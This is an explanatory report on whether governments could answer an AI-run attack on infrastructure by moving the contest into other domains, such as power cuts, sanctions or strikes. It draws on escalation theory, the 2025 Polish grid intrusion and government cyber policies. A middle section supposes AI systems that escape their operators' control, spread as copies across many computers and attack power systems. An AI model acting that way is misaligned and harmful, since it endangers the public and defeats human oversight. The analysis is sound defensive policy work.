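# Horizontal and cross-domain escalation against AI-run digital attacks

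## What are horizontal and cross-domain escalation?

Horizontal escalation widens a conflict to new places, targets or parties. Cross-domain escalation means answering an attack in one area of action with a move in another, as when a government answers a cyberattack with sanctions or an air strike. Both ideas come from the study of war between states, and the practice is much older than the terms. Lindsay and Gartzke (2016) point out in *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence* that Sparta threatened Athens with its army while Athens threatened Sparta with its fleet. The phrase "cross-domain deterrence" seems to have appeared only around 2010, in the American military command that oversees nuclear weapons, when officials were worried about attacks on satellites and computer networks. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes the subject newly relevant because people may one day face a digital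 attacker that they cannot beat by digital means.

### An attack on power stations

Suppose an attacker is disabling power stations through their control software. Engineers remove it from one plant but lose two more, and whenever they change the passwords, the attacker has the new ones within an hour. After some days, the people in charge give up on keeping it out and start to consider other responses. They could cut the electricity to the computers it works from, freeze the money that pays for them, or bomb the buildings that house them.

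Parts of this have already happened. On the morning of 29 December 2025, an intruder stopped the steam turbine at a Polish heat and power plant that serves about 50,000 people. *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, by Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, reports that the intruder entered a wind farm through its internet-facing firewall, crossed into a private mobile network belonging to the grid operator, and found on it a controller inside the heat plant that still had its factory password. After exploring for a week, the intruder switched the small industrial computers that ran the machinery to "stop" and locked them with a password. The operators began repairs at about 7:30, although the intruder stayed in the network until about 10:10. They succeeded by resetting the controllers and loading backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

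The same day's attacks also hit more than 30 wind and solar farms and a larger plant that heats almost half a million homes and businesses. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) likened the attacks to arson. In the summer of 2026, a suspected Iranian operation took a British power plant offline for four days, according to Zorz's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026), though the national supply did not noticeably suffer. Human crews with ordinary tools could have done all of this. The imagined case differs only in that repairs never catch up with the damage.

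### Domains and directions

A domain is an area of action with its own means and rules. Armed forces usually count five: land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Cyberspace is a recent addition; the United States established its Cyber Command in 2010, and NATO recognised cyberspace as a domain of operations in 2016 (Lindsay and Gartzke, 2020, *Politics by many other means*). Law and the economy should also count as domains, since a court order or an account freeze can sometimes achieve what a weapon would.

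*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study by RAND, an American research organisation that works largely for the armed forces, proposes that a conflict escalates when it grows in intensity or scope past a threshold that at least one side considers significant. By this definition, a heavier attack isn't always an escalation. *Understanding Escalation*, a later RAND study (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a fistfight that turns into a knife fight. Thresholds are subjective, and the two sides may disagree about where they lie. During NATO's air campaign in Bosnia in 1995, planners chose cruise missiles for one target simply because they suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders had not seen NATO use such missiles in that conflict before, and took them for a major escalation.

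Vertical escalation raises the intensity of a conflict. Germany did this in the First World War when it introduced poison gas: the enemy and the front stayed the same, and the weapon was worse. Iraq escalated horizontally in 1991 when it fired missiles at Israel, which was not a party to the war, in the hope of improving its position against the coalition that was bombing it. (Israel stayed out, so the move failed.)

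*Deterrence and Escalation in Cross-domain Operations*, a 2011 paper by Manzo from the US National Defense University, gives a hypothetical example of cross-domain escalation. An enemy destroys American reconnaissance satellites, and the United States responds by attacking the enemy's air defences so that its aircraft can fly in and see what the satellites no longer can. To American planners this only restores what they had lost, but the other side sees bombs falling on its territory in response to an attack in orbit that may have hurt nobody.

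Manzo also noticed that "cross-domain" has two meanings. It can refer to where the weapon and the target are, in which case a missile launched from the ground at a satellite crosses domains but a satellite that rams another satellite does not. It can also refer to where the effects occur. By that definition, the attack on the power stations was already cross-domain, because someone changed software settings and a turbine stopped. If the defenders responded with bombs, they would therefore not be the first to take the conflict outside cyberspace, which matters if they later have to argue about who escalated.

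Crossing into another domain is not necessarily escalation. Manzo argues that whether an act is escalation should depend on its real-world effects, which seems right, though incomplete. Freezing a bank account in reply to a blackout moves the conflict into the economy but is milder than the blackout. Bombing an occupied building in reply to an outage that no customer noticed would be escalation by almost any standard.

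But governments have no agreed scale for comparing such effects. In another of Manzo's examples, China jams American satellites in a crisis and the United States uses a cyberattack to scramble Chinese tracking data. The reply is arguably proportionate, because it does no physical damage and affects only systems already in use against the satellites, but it is also arguably escalatory, because it opens a new domain and because Chinese leaders might not distinguish an intrusion into military networks from one into the networks that keep them in power. Replying in kind avoids some of this ambiguity. Thomas Schelling, the American strategist on whom Manzo draws, thought that an opponent understands a punishment better when it resembles the offence. A defender who responds in a different place or domain gives up some of that clarity.

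A single act can also be several kinds of escalation at once. RAND's researchers give the example of a blockade of the enemy's homeland during a limited regional war, which intensifies the war, extends its area and changes what it is about. Herman Kahn, who wrote the best-known Cold War book on escalation, called the mixture of vertical and horizontal escalation "compounding escalation".

If the attacker's computers were in a rented hall in a third country, the defenders' last option would be to bomb the hall. That would be vertical escalation because it moves from sabotage to explosives, horizontal because it brings in a country that had no part in the conflict, and cross-domain because it answers software with an air strike. If the hall were in the defenders' own capital, they could have the local utility cut its power, which would cross a domain without being vertical or horizontal in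 any serious sense.

### What the move is for

RAND's researchers concluded that calling an act vertical or horizontal explains little about it, and that its motive usually explains more. A defender considering bombing the attacker's computers could have any of three motives.

To prevent an attack, the defender may announce in advance that it will bomb any computers used against its power stations. This is deterrence, which means preventing an action by making the other side expect that retaliation will outweigh any gain (punishment) or that the action will fail (denial). The bombing threat is an example of punishment, while tested backups that can get a turbine running again within hours are an example of denial.

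Once the attack is under way, the defender may try coercion, which means hurting the attacker, or threatening to, to make it stop. For example, the defender might bomb one building and warn that others will follow. Schelling called this compellence and used "coercion" to cover deterrence as well, as Lindsay and Gartzke explain in their 2016 chapter. The narrower meaning is more useful when an attack is already causing damage.

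The defender may instead bomb all the computers running the attack, so that it can't continue. This is disabling, which removes the attacker's ability to act, whatever it wants or fears. Schelling called this "brute force" and contrasted it with "the power to hurt".

Two examples show the difference. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor to delay the development of a nuclear weapon. The raid also sent a message, but Mazarr and colleagues note that Israel did not expect it to lessen Saddam Hussein's desire for the bomb. The raid could delay the weapon even if he still wanted one. The United States bombed North Vietnam in Operation Rolling Thunder partly to weaken the country's ability to fight, but its main purpose was to persuade the government in Hanoi that the war would bring too many losses, which it failed to do.

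Coercion and disabling also have different practical requirements. Coercion can succeed with half the computers still running, provided that the attacker can call off the attack and believes the bombing will then end. Disabling fails if the surviving half is enough to continue the attack, so it requires a nearly complete list of targets, but it doesn't depend on what the attacker believes or agrees to.

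The two can also conflict. A threat works only if the target knows about it, whereas some military actions depend on surprise, and Lindsay and Gartzke observe that a target can use a warning to adjust its defences. If a defender tells the attacker that it has found the computers, the attacker has time to move. A defender with only one good chance to disable the attacker may do better to make no threat.

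How much this distinction matters depends on whether the attacker can feel fear. Threats work by influencing what their target thinks, and the American military's definition of deterrence, which Lindsay and Gartzke dissect, requires a credible threat and a belief about costs. An AI has no family and no prison sentence to dread, and it may not value its own survival. Not every such system would necessarily be indifferent to punishment, but punishment would have no effect on one that was. Denial might still deter it, because it could decide not to waste effort on a plan it expects to fail. Disabling the system would work either way, if the defender could manage it.

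Strategists have faced a similar problem before. In 2008, RAND researchers judged that jihadist groups were hard to deter and advised the United States to constrain or, ideally, eliminate their ability to escalate. In the terms above, they recommended shifting from deterrence to disabling. Lindsay and Gartzke doubt that terrorists are as undeterrable as people assume, because force that worked against them should frighten others.

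The analogy with AI has a weakness in any case. RAND's reason was partly that the groups reject the established order, and partly that threats lack credibility against people nobody can find. If an attacker simply doesn't fear punishment, that is an argument for disabling it, but an attacker that is hard to find is hard to disable as well as punish, because both depend on reaching it.

### Three kinds of attacker

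So far "the attacker" has been undefined. Whom the defenders can reach depends on whom they count as the attacker, and three cases need separate treatment.

In a **state-directed AI attack**, AI carries out most of the attack on a government's orders. The defender can strike that government's forces, bring legal claims against it and sanction its banks and officials, much as it could if the hackers were human.

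A **hosted AI** acts outside its operator's control while still running on the operator's computers. The defender can sue or sanction the operator and, in an extreme case, could strike its data centre. If the operator also wants the system shut down, calling the operator may be more effective.

A **dispersed AI** is outside human control and runs as copies on many computers in many places. No one ordered its attack, so the defender can only strike or seize individual machines, whose owners may be victims too, and use lawsuits and sanctions against people or firms that knowingly keep the copies running.

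How well each purpose applies depends on the attacker. A defender can try to deter or coerce a government by threatening its territory, its money or its officials' hold on office. With a hosted AI, the defender may not need to know what would deter the system, because somebody can turn off the machines. A dispersed AI may not respond to threats, and disabling it requires finding enough of the copies.

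A stopped turbine would look the same to a manager in all three cases. The Polish heat plant had maintenance under way that morning and at first blamed the failure on a mistake by the contractor's engineers. Even after the authorities recognised an attack on the country's energy sector, specialists disagreed about which group was responsible, although they had watched the suspected groups for years. According to The Hacker News (2026), CERT Polska pointed to a group with suspected links to Russia's security service, the FSB, while the security companies ESET and Dragos pointed, with moderate confidence, to a different one.

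### The proposition

The proposition to be tested is that an AI far better than people at digital conflict may still lose if people move the contest elsewhere. The same logic applies in duelling. Lindsay and Gartzke write in their 2020 article that a man who is good with a foil will want swords, while a weaker fencer may prefer pistols even though someone is then more likely to die. Any AI needs computers and electricity, and skill at intrusion does not by itself secure them. If the defenders can take them away and the AI has no reply that would improve its position, the defenders have what strategists call escalation dominance, however badly they are doing inside the network.

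The proposition could be false, because the side that is weaker in one domain may also be weaker in the next. In 1940 Germany could not get an army past the Royal Navy, so it tried to defeat the Royal Air Force first and leave the ships exposed. It lost in the air as well and gave up the invasion. Changing domains can also be more dangerous for the side that does it. A country that shuts down its own data centres or bombs someone else's could easily do itself more harm than the attacker was doing.

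The most awkward problem is that the other domains are no longer separate from the digital one. Armies send orders, banks send payments and utilities send switching commands through computer networks, which is why Lindsay and Gartzke call the cyber domain "inherently cross-domain". People who move the contest to the power grid or the banking system may find the same opponent there. The proposition can hold only to the extent that they can still find the attacker's machines, give orders and cut off supplies without relying on systems the attacker has already entered.

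## When does moving a contest elsewhere help the defender?

Moving a contest elsewhere helps the defender only if the attacker cannot respond well there. The United States doubted that it could match Soviet ground forces near the Soviet Union's borders, so American strategists spent much of the Cold War studying whether it could do better by fighting somewhere else or with other weapons.

### Kahn's ladder

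Herman Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965) describes a confrontation between two nuclear-armed superpowers as a ladder of 44 rungs. The lowest is the "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, according to The Harvard Crimson's *On War and Violence* (1965). The highest is "spasm war", in which a country fires its whole arsenal. More than half of the rungs involve nuclear weapons.

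The ladder gave leaders many stopping places between peace and total war. In *Reconstructing the Ladder*, Lo, Ng and Lo infer that a country can be strong on some rungs and weak on others, because diplomats and economic officials do the work on the lower rungs, while armies and missile crews do it on the higher ones. A country that is losing on one rung might therefore do better on a higher one.

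Moving a contest elsewhere helps the defender when the opponent has no useful reply, a position known as escalation dominance. By RAND's account, NATO came close to this position in 1999, when it bombed Serbia over Kosovo. The Serbian government hoped that its air defences, NATO's bombing errors or help from abroad would weaken the alliance's resolve, and it gave in when none of them did.

RAND's researchers think true dominance is rare, since even a very weak enemy can usually try something else, such as guerrilla warfare or using its own citizens as human shields. India and Pakistan, for example, spent years looking for answers to each other's moves. After terrorists linked to Pakistan attacked the Indian parliament in 2001, India mobilised its main army so slowly that Pakistan had time to prepare and other governments had time to intervene. India then developed a doctrine called Cold Start,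 for strikes quick enough to land before either could happen and small enough to give Pakistan no excuse for using nuclear weapons. In 2011 Pakistan tested a short-range nuclear missile, the Nasr. Lo and colleagues report that many observers saw it as an attempt to make even a small Indian strike a nuclear risk.

The ladder metaphor also makes escalation look more deliberate than it is. RAND's researchers object that nobody can fall up a ladder, whereas countries can easily stumble into a bigger war. They prefer the image of someone climbing along the side of a ravine, with the worst outcome at the bottom. Going down a little may help, provided the climber stays in control.

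### Resolve and shared risk

The danger of catastrophe matters most when both sides would suffer it. In *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter*, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that military superiority stopped guaranteeing victory once each superpower could destroy the other's cities even after absorbing a first strike. He later devoted a chapter of *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984) to escalation dominance and "competition in risk-taking", Thomas Schelling's phrase.

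Even if NATO had been sure to win a limited nuclear exchange in Europe, the Soviet Union could have kept fighting or escalated one step further, without finding another level of escalation at which it could win. It would have known that each step made an all-out war more likely and that both sides would lose such a war. The side that cared less about the issue, or was more frightened, would have given way first, even if it had the better weapons.

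Schelling applied this reasoning to the defence of West Berlin. *Book Review Roundtable The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later* recounts his view that the purpose of using a nuclear weapon there would be to "pose a higher level of risk to the enemy", not to win the battle. Kahn didn't deny this, and The New York Review of Books quotes him defining escalation as a "competition in risk-taking". The remaining dispute is over how much an advantage on one rung of the escalation ladder is worth in such a competition.

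A defender who moves a contest to another domain may have the advantage there and still back down if the attacker has more resolve. War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake* warns that America's rivals could plausibly judge that they have decisively more resolve than the United States in a conflict over Taiwan, South Korea or Lithuania. Heinrichs still wants the United States to have the advantage, and in *Relearning Escalation Dynamics* urges it to convince its adversaries that they cannot out-escalate it.

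Jervis's objection seems strongest where both sides face a disaster that neither could survive. Serbia could not threaten NATO with such a disaster, and NATO's military advantage mattered more. But in RAND's account, the outcome still depended on NATO's resolve, which grew during the campaign although Serbia had hoped it would break.

### The Reagan administration's plan

Horizontal escalation became a serious American policy idea after the Iranian revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, both in 1979. *Horizontal Escalation* (Fitzsimmons, 2019) traces its history from a top-secret Pentagon paper of October 1980. President Carter's officials feared that the Soviet Union would invade Iran next. Pentagon staff examined ten ways of responding elsewhere, including striking Cuba, blockading ports and supporting insurgents in countries allied with Moscow. They thought such a response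 might change the Soviet calculation, give the United States something to trade in a settlement, or force the Soviet Union to divert troops.

The participants disagreed, largely because they started from different views of the fighting in Iran. Some assumed that Iran could not be defended directly, so they saw an attack elsewhere as a risky but acceptable alternative to losing the country or using nuclear weapons. Others saw it as an addition to a direct defence and doubted that it would add much. Walter Slocombe, a senior policy official, complained that feasible options, like hitting Cuba, were too minor to affect what the Soviets did in Iran, and that the US could not rely on more significant ones, like a Chinese attack on the Soviet Union, being feasible.

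The Reagan administration was keener on moving a contest elsewhere. In its 1982 report to Congress, the Defense Department said the best deterrent to Soviet aggression was the prospect of combat with American forces, together with the prospect that "we might carry the war to other arenas". Officials spoke of retaliating in Cuba, Libya, Vietnam or Soviet Asia if the Soviet Union attacked in the Persian Gulf. They also considered the idea for a war in Europe, as an alternative to using nuclear weapons first.

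The navy used horizontal escalation as one of several arguments for building more ships, because a large fleet could attack Soviet ships and coasts all over the world, wherever the war had begun. The administration's leaders stopped mentioning the idea after the first few years, though they never renounced it. They never had occasion to try it, so the historical record contains plans and arguments but no test of whether it works.

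### Epstein's critique

The American scholar Joshua Epstein criticized the idea in a 1983 article, *Horizontal Escalation: Sour Notes of a Recurrent Theme*. He began by asking what an attack elsewhere was supposed to achieve, and Fitzsimmons lists the four possible goals Epstein identified. The United States might want to deter by threatening punishment, take a "hostage" (territory or another asset) to hand back in a settlement, keep what it took as compensation for what it had lost, or tie down Soviet forces and distract Soviet leaders.

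Epstein then pointed out that such an attack's power to make Moscow stop depends on how much Moscow values the target, not on how easily the United States can hit it. The Soviet leadership cared little about the targets the United States could most easily strike, and attacking the ones it valued highly was most likely to cause a larger war.

A target in between might have worked, but Washington would have had to know what the Kremlin valued, and how much, to choose it. Epstein thought this was uncertain in peacetime and more so in war, partly because "values change". The ships and aircraft sent to the second front would also be unavailable for the first, as Reagan's own classified 1982 strategy acknowledged. Epstein concluded that horizontal escalation was neither a clear strategy nor a credible one.

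In a 1984 study for the Pentagon, RAND was similarly sceptical and added that the Soviet Union could open new fronts of its own. In 2008, RAND researchers looking back thought the idea had failed because Moscow might have cared little about losing its outlying interests if it was about to defeat NATO.

This critique is persuasive about coercion, which is what the planners mostly had in mind. Bombing Cuba could have made Soviet leaders regret sending tanks into Iran, but it would not have stopped the tanks. The critique is less persuasive about disabling. If American forces had been able to cut the invaders' only fuel supply, they would not have had to guess how much Soviet leaders cared about fuel, though they would still have had to worry about how those leaders would respond.

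### Four options against Russia

Fitzsimmons, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, revisited the question with a scenario in which Russia seizes territory in the Baltic states without using nuclear weapons, and NATO faces a costly counterattack to retake it. He judged each response elsewhere by its value, its risk of further escalation and how much it would take from other priorities, for example by drawing forces away from Europe. He insisted on comparing the escalation risk with that of a direct counterattack, which would also be considerable, rather than with the risk of doing nothing.

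**Striking Russian forces in Syria** would have been the easiest option. Russia had perhaps a few thousand people there at the time, many at fixed bases within reach of American cruise missiles. The strikes would not have hit Russian territory, and Moscow could hardly have mistaken them for an attack on its nuclear forces. But Fitzsimmons judged the stakes in Syria too small to make Russia give up a gamble as large as a Baltic invasion.

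**Stopping Russian ships and seaborne trade** would do more damage, and with little bloodshed. More than 80 per cent of Russia's crude oil exports went by sea, and oil and gas provided over a third of the federal budget. Fitzsimmons thought this option had some deterrent value and a manageable escalation risk, but doubted it would reverse an invasion. War in the Baltic would already have stopped much of the trade, Russia could still trade overland with China, and a blockade would occupy many ships that NATO needed elsewhere.

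**Strikes on bases in Russia's Far East** could cripple parts of the Pacific Fleet. If NATO had not yet hit Russian territory in Europe, the strikes might also cross a threshold and provoke limited nuclear use, and Russian leaders could mistake them for the start of an attempt to destroy their nuclear submarines and bombers. The United States would use up long-range missiles it also needed in Europe and to deter China. Fitzsimmons expected the strikes to do real damage but not to change Moscow's choices decisively.

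**Seizing Crimea** was the only option that threatened something Russia might value as much as its gains in the Baltic, and the only one likely to draw significant Russian forces away. For the same reasons, Fitzsimmons thought it the most likely to provoke escalation, including nuclear use. An invasion would also be about as difficult as the counterattack it was meant to avoid.

Slocombe had complained about the same pattern four decades earlier. A target's value and escalation risk rise together, because both depend on how much the opponent cares about it. Hal Brands, an American historian, reached a similar conclusion in a column for The Japan Times, calling horizontal escalation alluring but unlikely to work.

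The Baltic case also shows why time matters. A government that invades a NATO country has presumably already decided it can bear some losses elsewhere, so moderate punishment is unlikely to change its plans. Heavier punishment may take months to have an effect, and by then the invading troops have dug in. Delay hurts the defender most when the attacker can finish quickly. If an attack does a little more damage every day, slow pressure might still take effect in time.

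Fitzsimmons left the strategy a small role. Before a war, Moscow could not be sure NATO would reject these options, and visible planning for them might make it more cautious. After an invasion but before the counterattack, a strike elsewhere could show that NATO was willing to take losses and meant to go through with the rest. Both uses depend on impressing the opponent, and some kinds of force do that much better than others.

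### What each domain is good for

Lindsay and Gartzke distinguish between "winning" and "warning". Winning means getting one's way, by fighting if necessary. Warning means making one's interests and intentions so clear that the other side would rather bargain than fight. A weapon may be good for one and poor for the other.

Aircraft are excellent at destroying an army in the open, but they can leave within hours, so an enemy may doubt that they will be there when the fighting starts. Ground troops may suffer more in stopping the same army, but they hold territory and can't easily leave. This is why American soldiers in Cold War Europe worked as a tripwire, a force whose presence made it hard for the United States to stay out of a war there. Warships can reach distant places and leave them just as easily, although a government that keeps hundreds of sailors within range of enemy missiles shows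 that it is serious.

Nuclear weapons and cyberattacks are at opposite extremes. Lindsay and Gartzke regard nuclear weapons as useful mainly for signalling which interests a country considers vital, since using them wins little that is worth having. Cyber operations are useful mainly for gathering intelligence and supporting other forces, and they depend on secrecy. A government that proves it has broken into a network has told the owner what to repair, and if it offers no proof, its threat sounds vague. (Governments have tried to solve this by threatening other kinds of retaliation for cyberattacks.)

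Changing domains also changes what the defender can achieve. If the engineers from the power-station example stop hacking back and the government publicly threatens the attacker's data centre, the defenders give up surprise in exchange for a clearer warning. This would be worthwhile only against an attacker who can be frightened and can't quickly move the computers.

Lindsay and Gartzke add that successful deterrence in one area gives a challenger reason to "design around" it in another, so a defender's best domain may be the one where it is least often attacked. A defender that moves a conflict to another domain also cannot count on it staying there. Lo and colleagues recall that in 2021 the United States tried to keep its cooperation with China on climate separate from their rivalry over everything else, and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, replied that the two could not be separated.

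### A model of the choice

A small model can illustrate how these considerations combine, using invented numbers. A defender under attack can stay in the domain where it is losing or move to another.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| V | Loss if the attack succeeds | 100 |
| p_s | Chance of stopping the attack by staying | 0.2 |
| p_m | Chance of stopping the attack by moving | 0.6 |
| c_s | Cost of staying | 2 |
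| c_m | Cost of moving | 15 |
| r | Chance that the attacker escalates in return | varies |
| L | Added loss if it does | 50 |

Moving pays if:

(p_m − p_s)V > (c_m − c_s) + rL

The left side is the damage the defender can expect to avoid by moving. The right side is the extra cost of the move plus the expected loss from counter-escalation.

If the defender stays, the attack has a 0.8 chance of success, for an expected loss of 80. Effort adds 2, bringing the total to 82. If the defender moves the contest elsewhere, the expected damage falls to 40 and effort adds 15. When r is 0.2, counter-escalation adds 10, for a total of 65. When r is 0.6, it adds 30, and the total of 85 is worse than staying. The two options break even at r = 0.54.

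The 1980 disagreement over Iran was in effect about p_s. A defender with a 0.5 chance of winning where it stands expects to lose only 52 by staying, and should not move even at r = 0.2. A defender that is worse at the present contest has more reason to move, but the move is no more likely to succeed.

Slocombe's complaint appears when p_m and r change together. A cautious move might cost 5, carry a 0.05 chance of counter-escalation and raise the chance of stopping the attack only from 0.2 to 0.22. Its expected loss would be 85.5, slightly worse than the bold move's at r = 0.6. The defender would do better to stay than to make either move.

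Jervis is concerned with L, the loss that counter-escalation could add. If L were 5,000, fifty times the damage of the original attack, a chance of just 1 per cent would add 50 to the expected loss from moving and rule the move out. An advantage in the new domain would not help much unless it also reduced that chance.

Fitzsimmons pointed out that staying may be dangerous too. If the attacker has a 0.2 chance of escalating anyway, with the same added loss of 50, the expected loss from staying is 92, and the bold move is better again even at r = 0.6. The choice therefore depends on how much risk the move adds.

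r is the hardest number for the defender to estimate, partly because the defender can provoke the other side without meaning to. Posen (1982), in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, warned that a major conventional war could push leaders towards decisions they did not intend. He feared, for example, that NATO's attacks on Soviet radars and missile submarines would make Moscow think it was about to lose its ability to retaliate, and so tempt it to use nuclear weapons while it could. In Korea in 1950, American leaders considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene if United Nations forces advanced into the north. Historians long assumed that the approach to the Chinese border had brought China in, until research in Chinese records suggested that the threshold was probably the 38th parallel, much further south. In the model, a defender that estimates r at 0.4 will move and expect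 to save 7. If the true figure is 0.6, it will be 3 worse off than if it had stayed.

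## What have governments threatened in reply to cyberattacks, and what does the law allow?

Governments can prevent misjudgements like the one in Korea by announcing in advance what they will respond to, and how. Since 2011 the United States and its allies have repeatedly claimed the right to answer a cyberattack with economic pressure or armed force, but they have rarely said how much damage would prompt such a response.

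### What governments have threatened

The Obama administration set the pattern in its May 2011 *International Strategy for Cyberspace*, which promised to treat a hostile act in cyberspace like any other threat to the country and reserved the right to use diplomatic, informational, military and economic means. The administration said it would try other options before military force "whenever we can", and would keep to international law. It treated criminals and other non-state attackers mainly as a matter for police and courts, and wanted every state to have procedures for catching and prosecuting them. But its only condition for responding to a hostile act was that a response be "warranted".

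NATO's threat rests on Article 5 of its founding treaty, under which members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, and each helps by taking whatever action it considers necessary, which may include force. In the *Wales Summit Declaration* of September 2014, the allies' leaders accepted that a cyberattack could do as much harm as a conventional one, and made cyber defence part of their collective defence. The North Atlantic Council, where members decide by consensus, would judge case by case whether a cyberattack triggered Article 5.

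NATO leaders went further in the *Brussels Summit Communiqué* (2021), saying that several significant cyberattacks might together amount to an armed attack. That makes it riskier for an attacker to rely on keeping each intrusion small. The leaders also said their response "need not be restricted to the cyber domain", but didn't specify how many attacks would count, over what period, or what the response would be. In Ankara in July 2026, they reaffirmed Article 5 and described space and cyber assets as complementing their nuclear, conventional and missile defences, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *NATO allies reaffirm commitment to Article 5 of Washington Treaty*. The published extracts contain no new threshold for cyberattacks.

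The European Union has been more specific about when it would use a milder response, sanctions. In May 2019 its governments set up a sanctions regime for cyberattacks from outside the Union that have, or could have had, a "significant effect". The criteria for significance include the scale of the disruption, the number of people and member states affected, the money lost and the kind of data stolen. The governments can freeze the assets of the people and organisations responsible, ban them from entering the EU and forbid Europeans to give them money. But the criteria contain no figures, and the member governments have to agree unanimously on each case. Sanctioning a hacker does not formally accuse a state, which probably makes agreement easier.

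The most drastic threat is in the US Defense Department's *Nuclear Posture Review* of February 2018. Under that review, the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", but these could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", such as those on civilians, infrastructure or the systems that control nuclear forces. The definition doesn't mention cyberattacks, but a sufficiently destructive one would fit it. The Biden administration dropped the definition in its 2022 review but maintained that nuclear weapons also deter a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks with strategic consequences.

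The Pentagon is revising its nuclear guidance again in 2026. Elbridge Colby, its policy chief, wants more options for using short-range ("tactical") weapons in a regional war with Russia or China. The administration has made no formal decision, according to The Insider's Russian summary of NBC News reporting. The stated policy on when the United States might use nuclear weapons is unchanged, according to Newsbomb's Greek summary of a Washington Times report. Neither summary mentions cyberattacks. The stated policy therefore still seems to allow a nuclear reply to a cyberattack, though it's hard to imagine one for anything short of a national catastrophe.

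The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), published on 6 March, is the most aggressive in tone. The administration promises to use "all instruments of national power" and not to confine its responses "to the 'cyber' realm". As a warning, it cites the operations against Iran's nuclear facilities and against Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader American forces captured. It also wants to defeat attackers before they breach American networks, so a response might come before any damage. The strategy sets no threshold for responding, although the administration accuses its predecessors of "ambiguous strategies".

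At a conference that month, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross argued that no adversary would threaten American infrastructure with physical weapons, because it knows that the response would be "rather dramatic", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *U.S. Cyber Strategy Aims to Reset Adversaries' Risk Calculus Amid Iran Threats* (2026). He wants adversaries to think the same way about cyberattacks. In *Doubling Down* (2026), a commentary published by RSIS in Singapore, Kevin Chen reads the sentence about the cyber realm as allowing military responses and even pre-emptive strikes.

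The threat is only partly new, since the Obama administration had already claimed the right to use military means in 2011. Trump's first administration promised in the White House's *National Cyber Strategy* (2018) to deter attackers and "if necessary, punish" them. The bigger change since 2011 is that the 2026 strategy omits the promise to try other options before force and does not mention international law.

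### Why leave the threshold vague?

One reason officials have given for the vagueness is that nobody can list in advance every attack that might deserve a response. Sorin Ducaru, then a senior NATO official, made this case in Breaking Defense's *NATO Hews to Strategic Ambiguity on Cyber Deterrence* (2014). He pointed out that NATO had invoked Article 5 only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which its founders had never contemplated.

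Uncertainty may also deter attackers. A NATO spokesperson suggested this to journalists at the Wales summit, according to International Business Times UK's *Nato Summit 2014* (2014). If NATO promised to respond to any cyberattack that killed ten people, an attacker could take it as permission to kill nine. A government that announces a precise threshold also has to respond when someone crosses it or lose credibility, even if responding would be unwise at the time.

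Critics reply that an attacker can't know to stay below a threshold that hasn't been defined. PRIO's *New NATO Cyber Defense Policy*, a comment from a Norwegian peace research institute, counts the undefined threshold among the policy's main weaknesses. The National Interest's *Would NATO Go to War Over a Cyberattack?* adds that adopting the principle means little until the allies show what they are willing to do, since they would first have to agree by consensus that an attack qualified. The vagueness may not deter an attacker who expects them to argue for weeks. The 2021 rule on cumulative attacks has the same problem, because an attacker doesn't know how close its previous attacks have brought it to the threshold.

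Ducaru's argument is a good reason not to publish a complete list, but a weaker reason to publish nothing. NATO could name a few attacks that it would certainly respond to, such as one that shut down hospitals across a member country, and decide the rest case by case. The more likely obstacle is that the allies don't agree on which attacks to name.

### The case for leaving cyberspace, and its critics

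Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) gives the clearest argument for threatening to respond outside cyberspace in *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* She argues that the United States wastes its strength when it answers cyberattacks only with proportional cyberattacks. Unlike its adversaries, it is unwilling to attack water systems and hospitals, and even when it has apparently shut down power grids, the effects have been targeted and temporary. Harding supports these restraints, but she argues that they deny the United States escalation dominance in a purely cyber fight and that its advantage lies in its other tools.

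Harding's argument resembles the proposition about AI, except that her defender is held back by scruples, whereas people facing a superior AI would be held back by a lack of skill. But a contest that has left cyberspace can return there, according to Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations. He writes in *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran* that adversaries that can't match American conventional power have strong incentives to retaliate through cyberspace. After the United States went to war with Iran in early 2026, hackers aligned with the Iranian state reportedly broke into American critical infrastructure.

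Ferren also doubts that Washington can carry out its threats. The strategy names no adversary, although American intelligence agencies had identified China as the most active and persistent cyber threat. The agency that protects civilian networks has lost roughly a third of its staff, and Cyber Command has a war to support. He sees promise in an executive order issued alongside the strategy, which calls for trade penalties against countries that harbour cybercriminals. Such penalties might change a government's behaviour where indictments and narrow sanctions have not. But the administration had already paused sanctions against China for Salt Typhoon, a large espionage campaign, to avoid disturbing trade talks.

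That pause is perhaps his most telling point, because sanctions are among the mildest cross-domain responses available, and the government still gave them up when they conflicted with something it wanted more. An adversary has reason to wonder whether it would use the harsher ones.

Other specialists question what the threat is for. In RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?* (2026), a collection of reactions from a British defence institute, Erica Lonergan argues that one part of the strategy combines two incompatible ideas: "shaping" an adversary's behaviour, which is coercion, and detecting and defeating attackers, which is closer to disabling them. In the same collection, James Lewis complains that the strategy doesn't assign any of its tasks to a specific agency. He also doubts its plan to "unleash" private companies against foreign networks, recalling that the Obama administration's Justice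 Department identified an approval process for hacking back but companies were afraid to use it. American law still forbids companies to disrupt other people's computers without authorisation.

Harding herself calls the document more a statement of goals than a strategy. She wants the government to judge proportionality by the whole pattern of attacks rather than the latest one, and to be ready to act before it is certain who was responsible, because she thinks the benefits of a strong response could outweigh the risk of blaming the wrong party. International law gives some support for considering the pattern, but very little for acting before the culprit is known.

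### When a cyberattack counts as an armed attack

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other, except in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" or when the Security Council authorises it. To bomb a data centre in self-defence after a cyberattack, a government must therefore show at least that the cyberattack was an armed attack.

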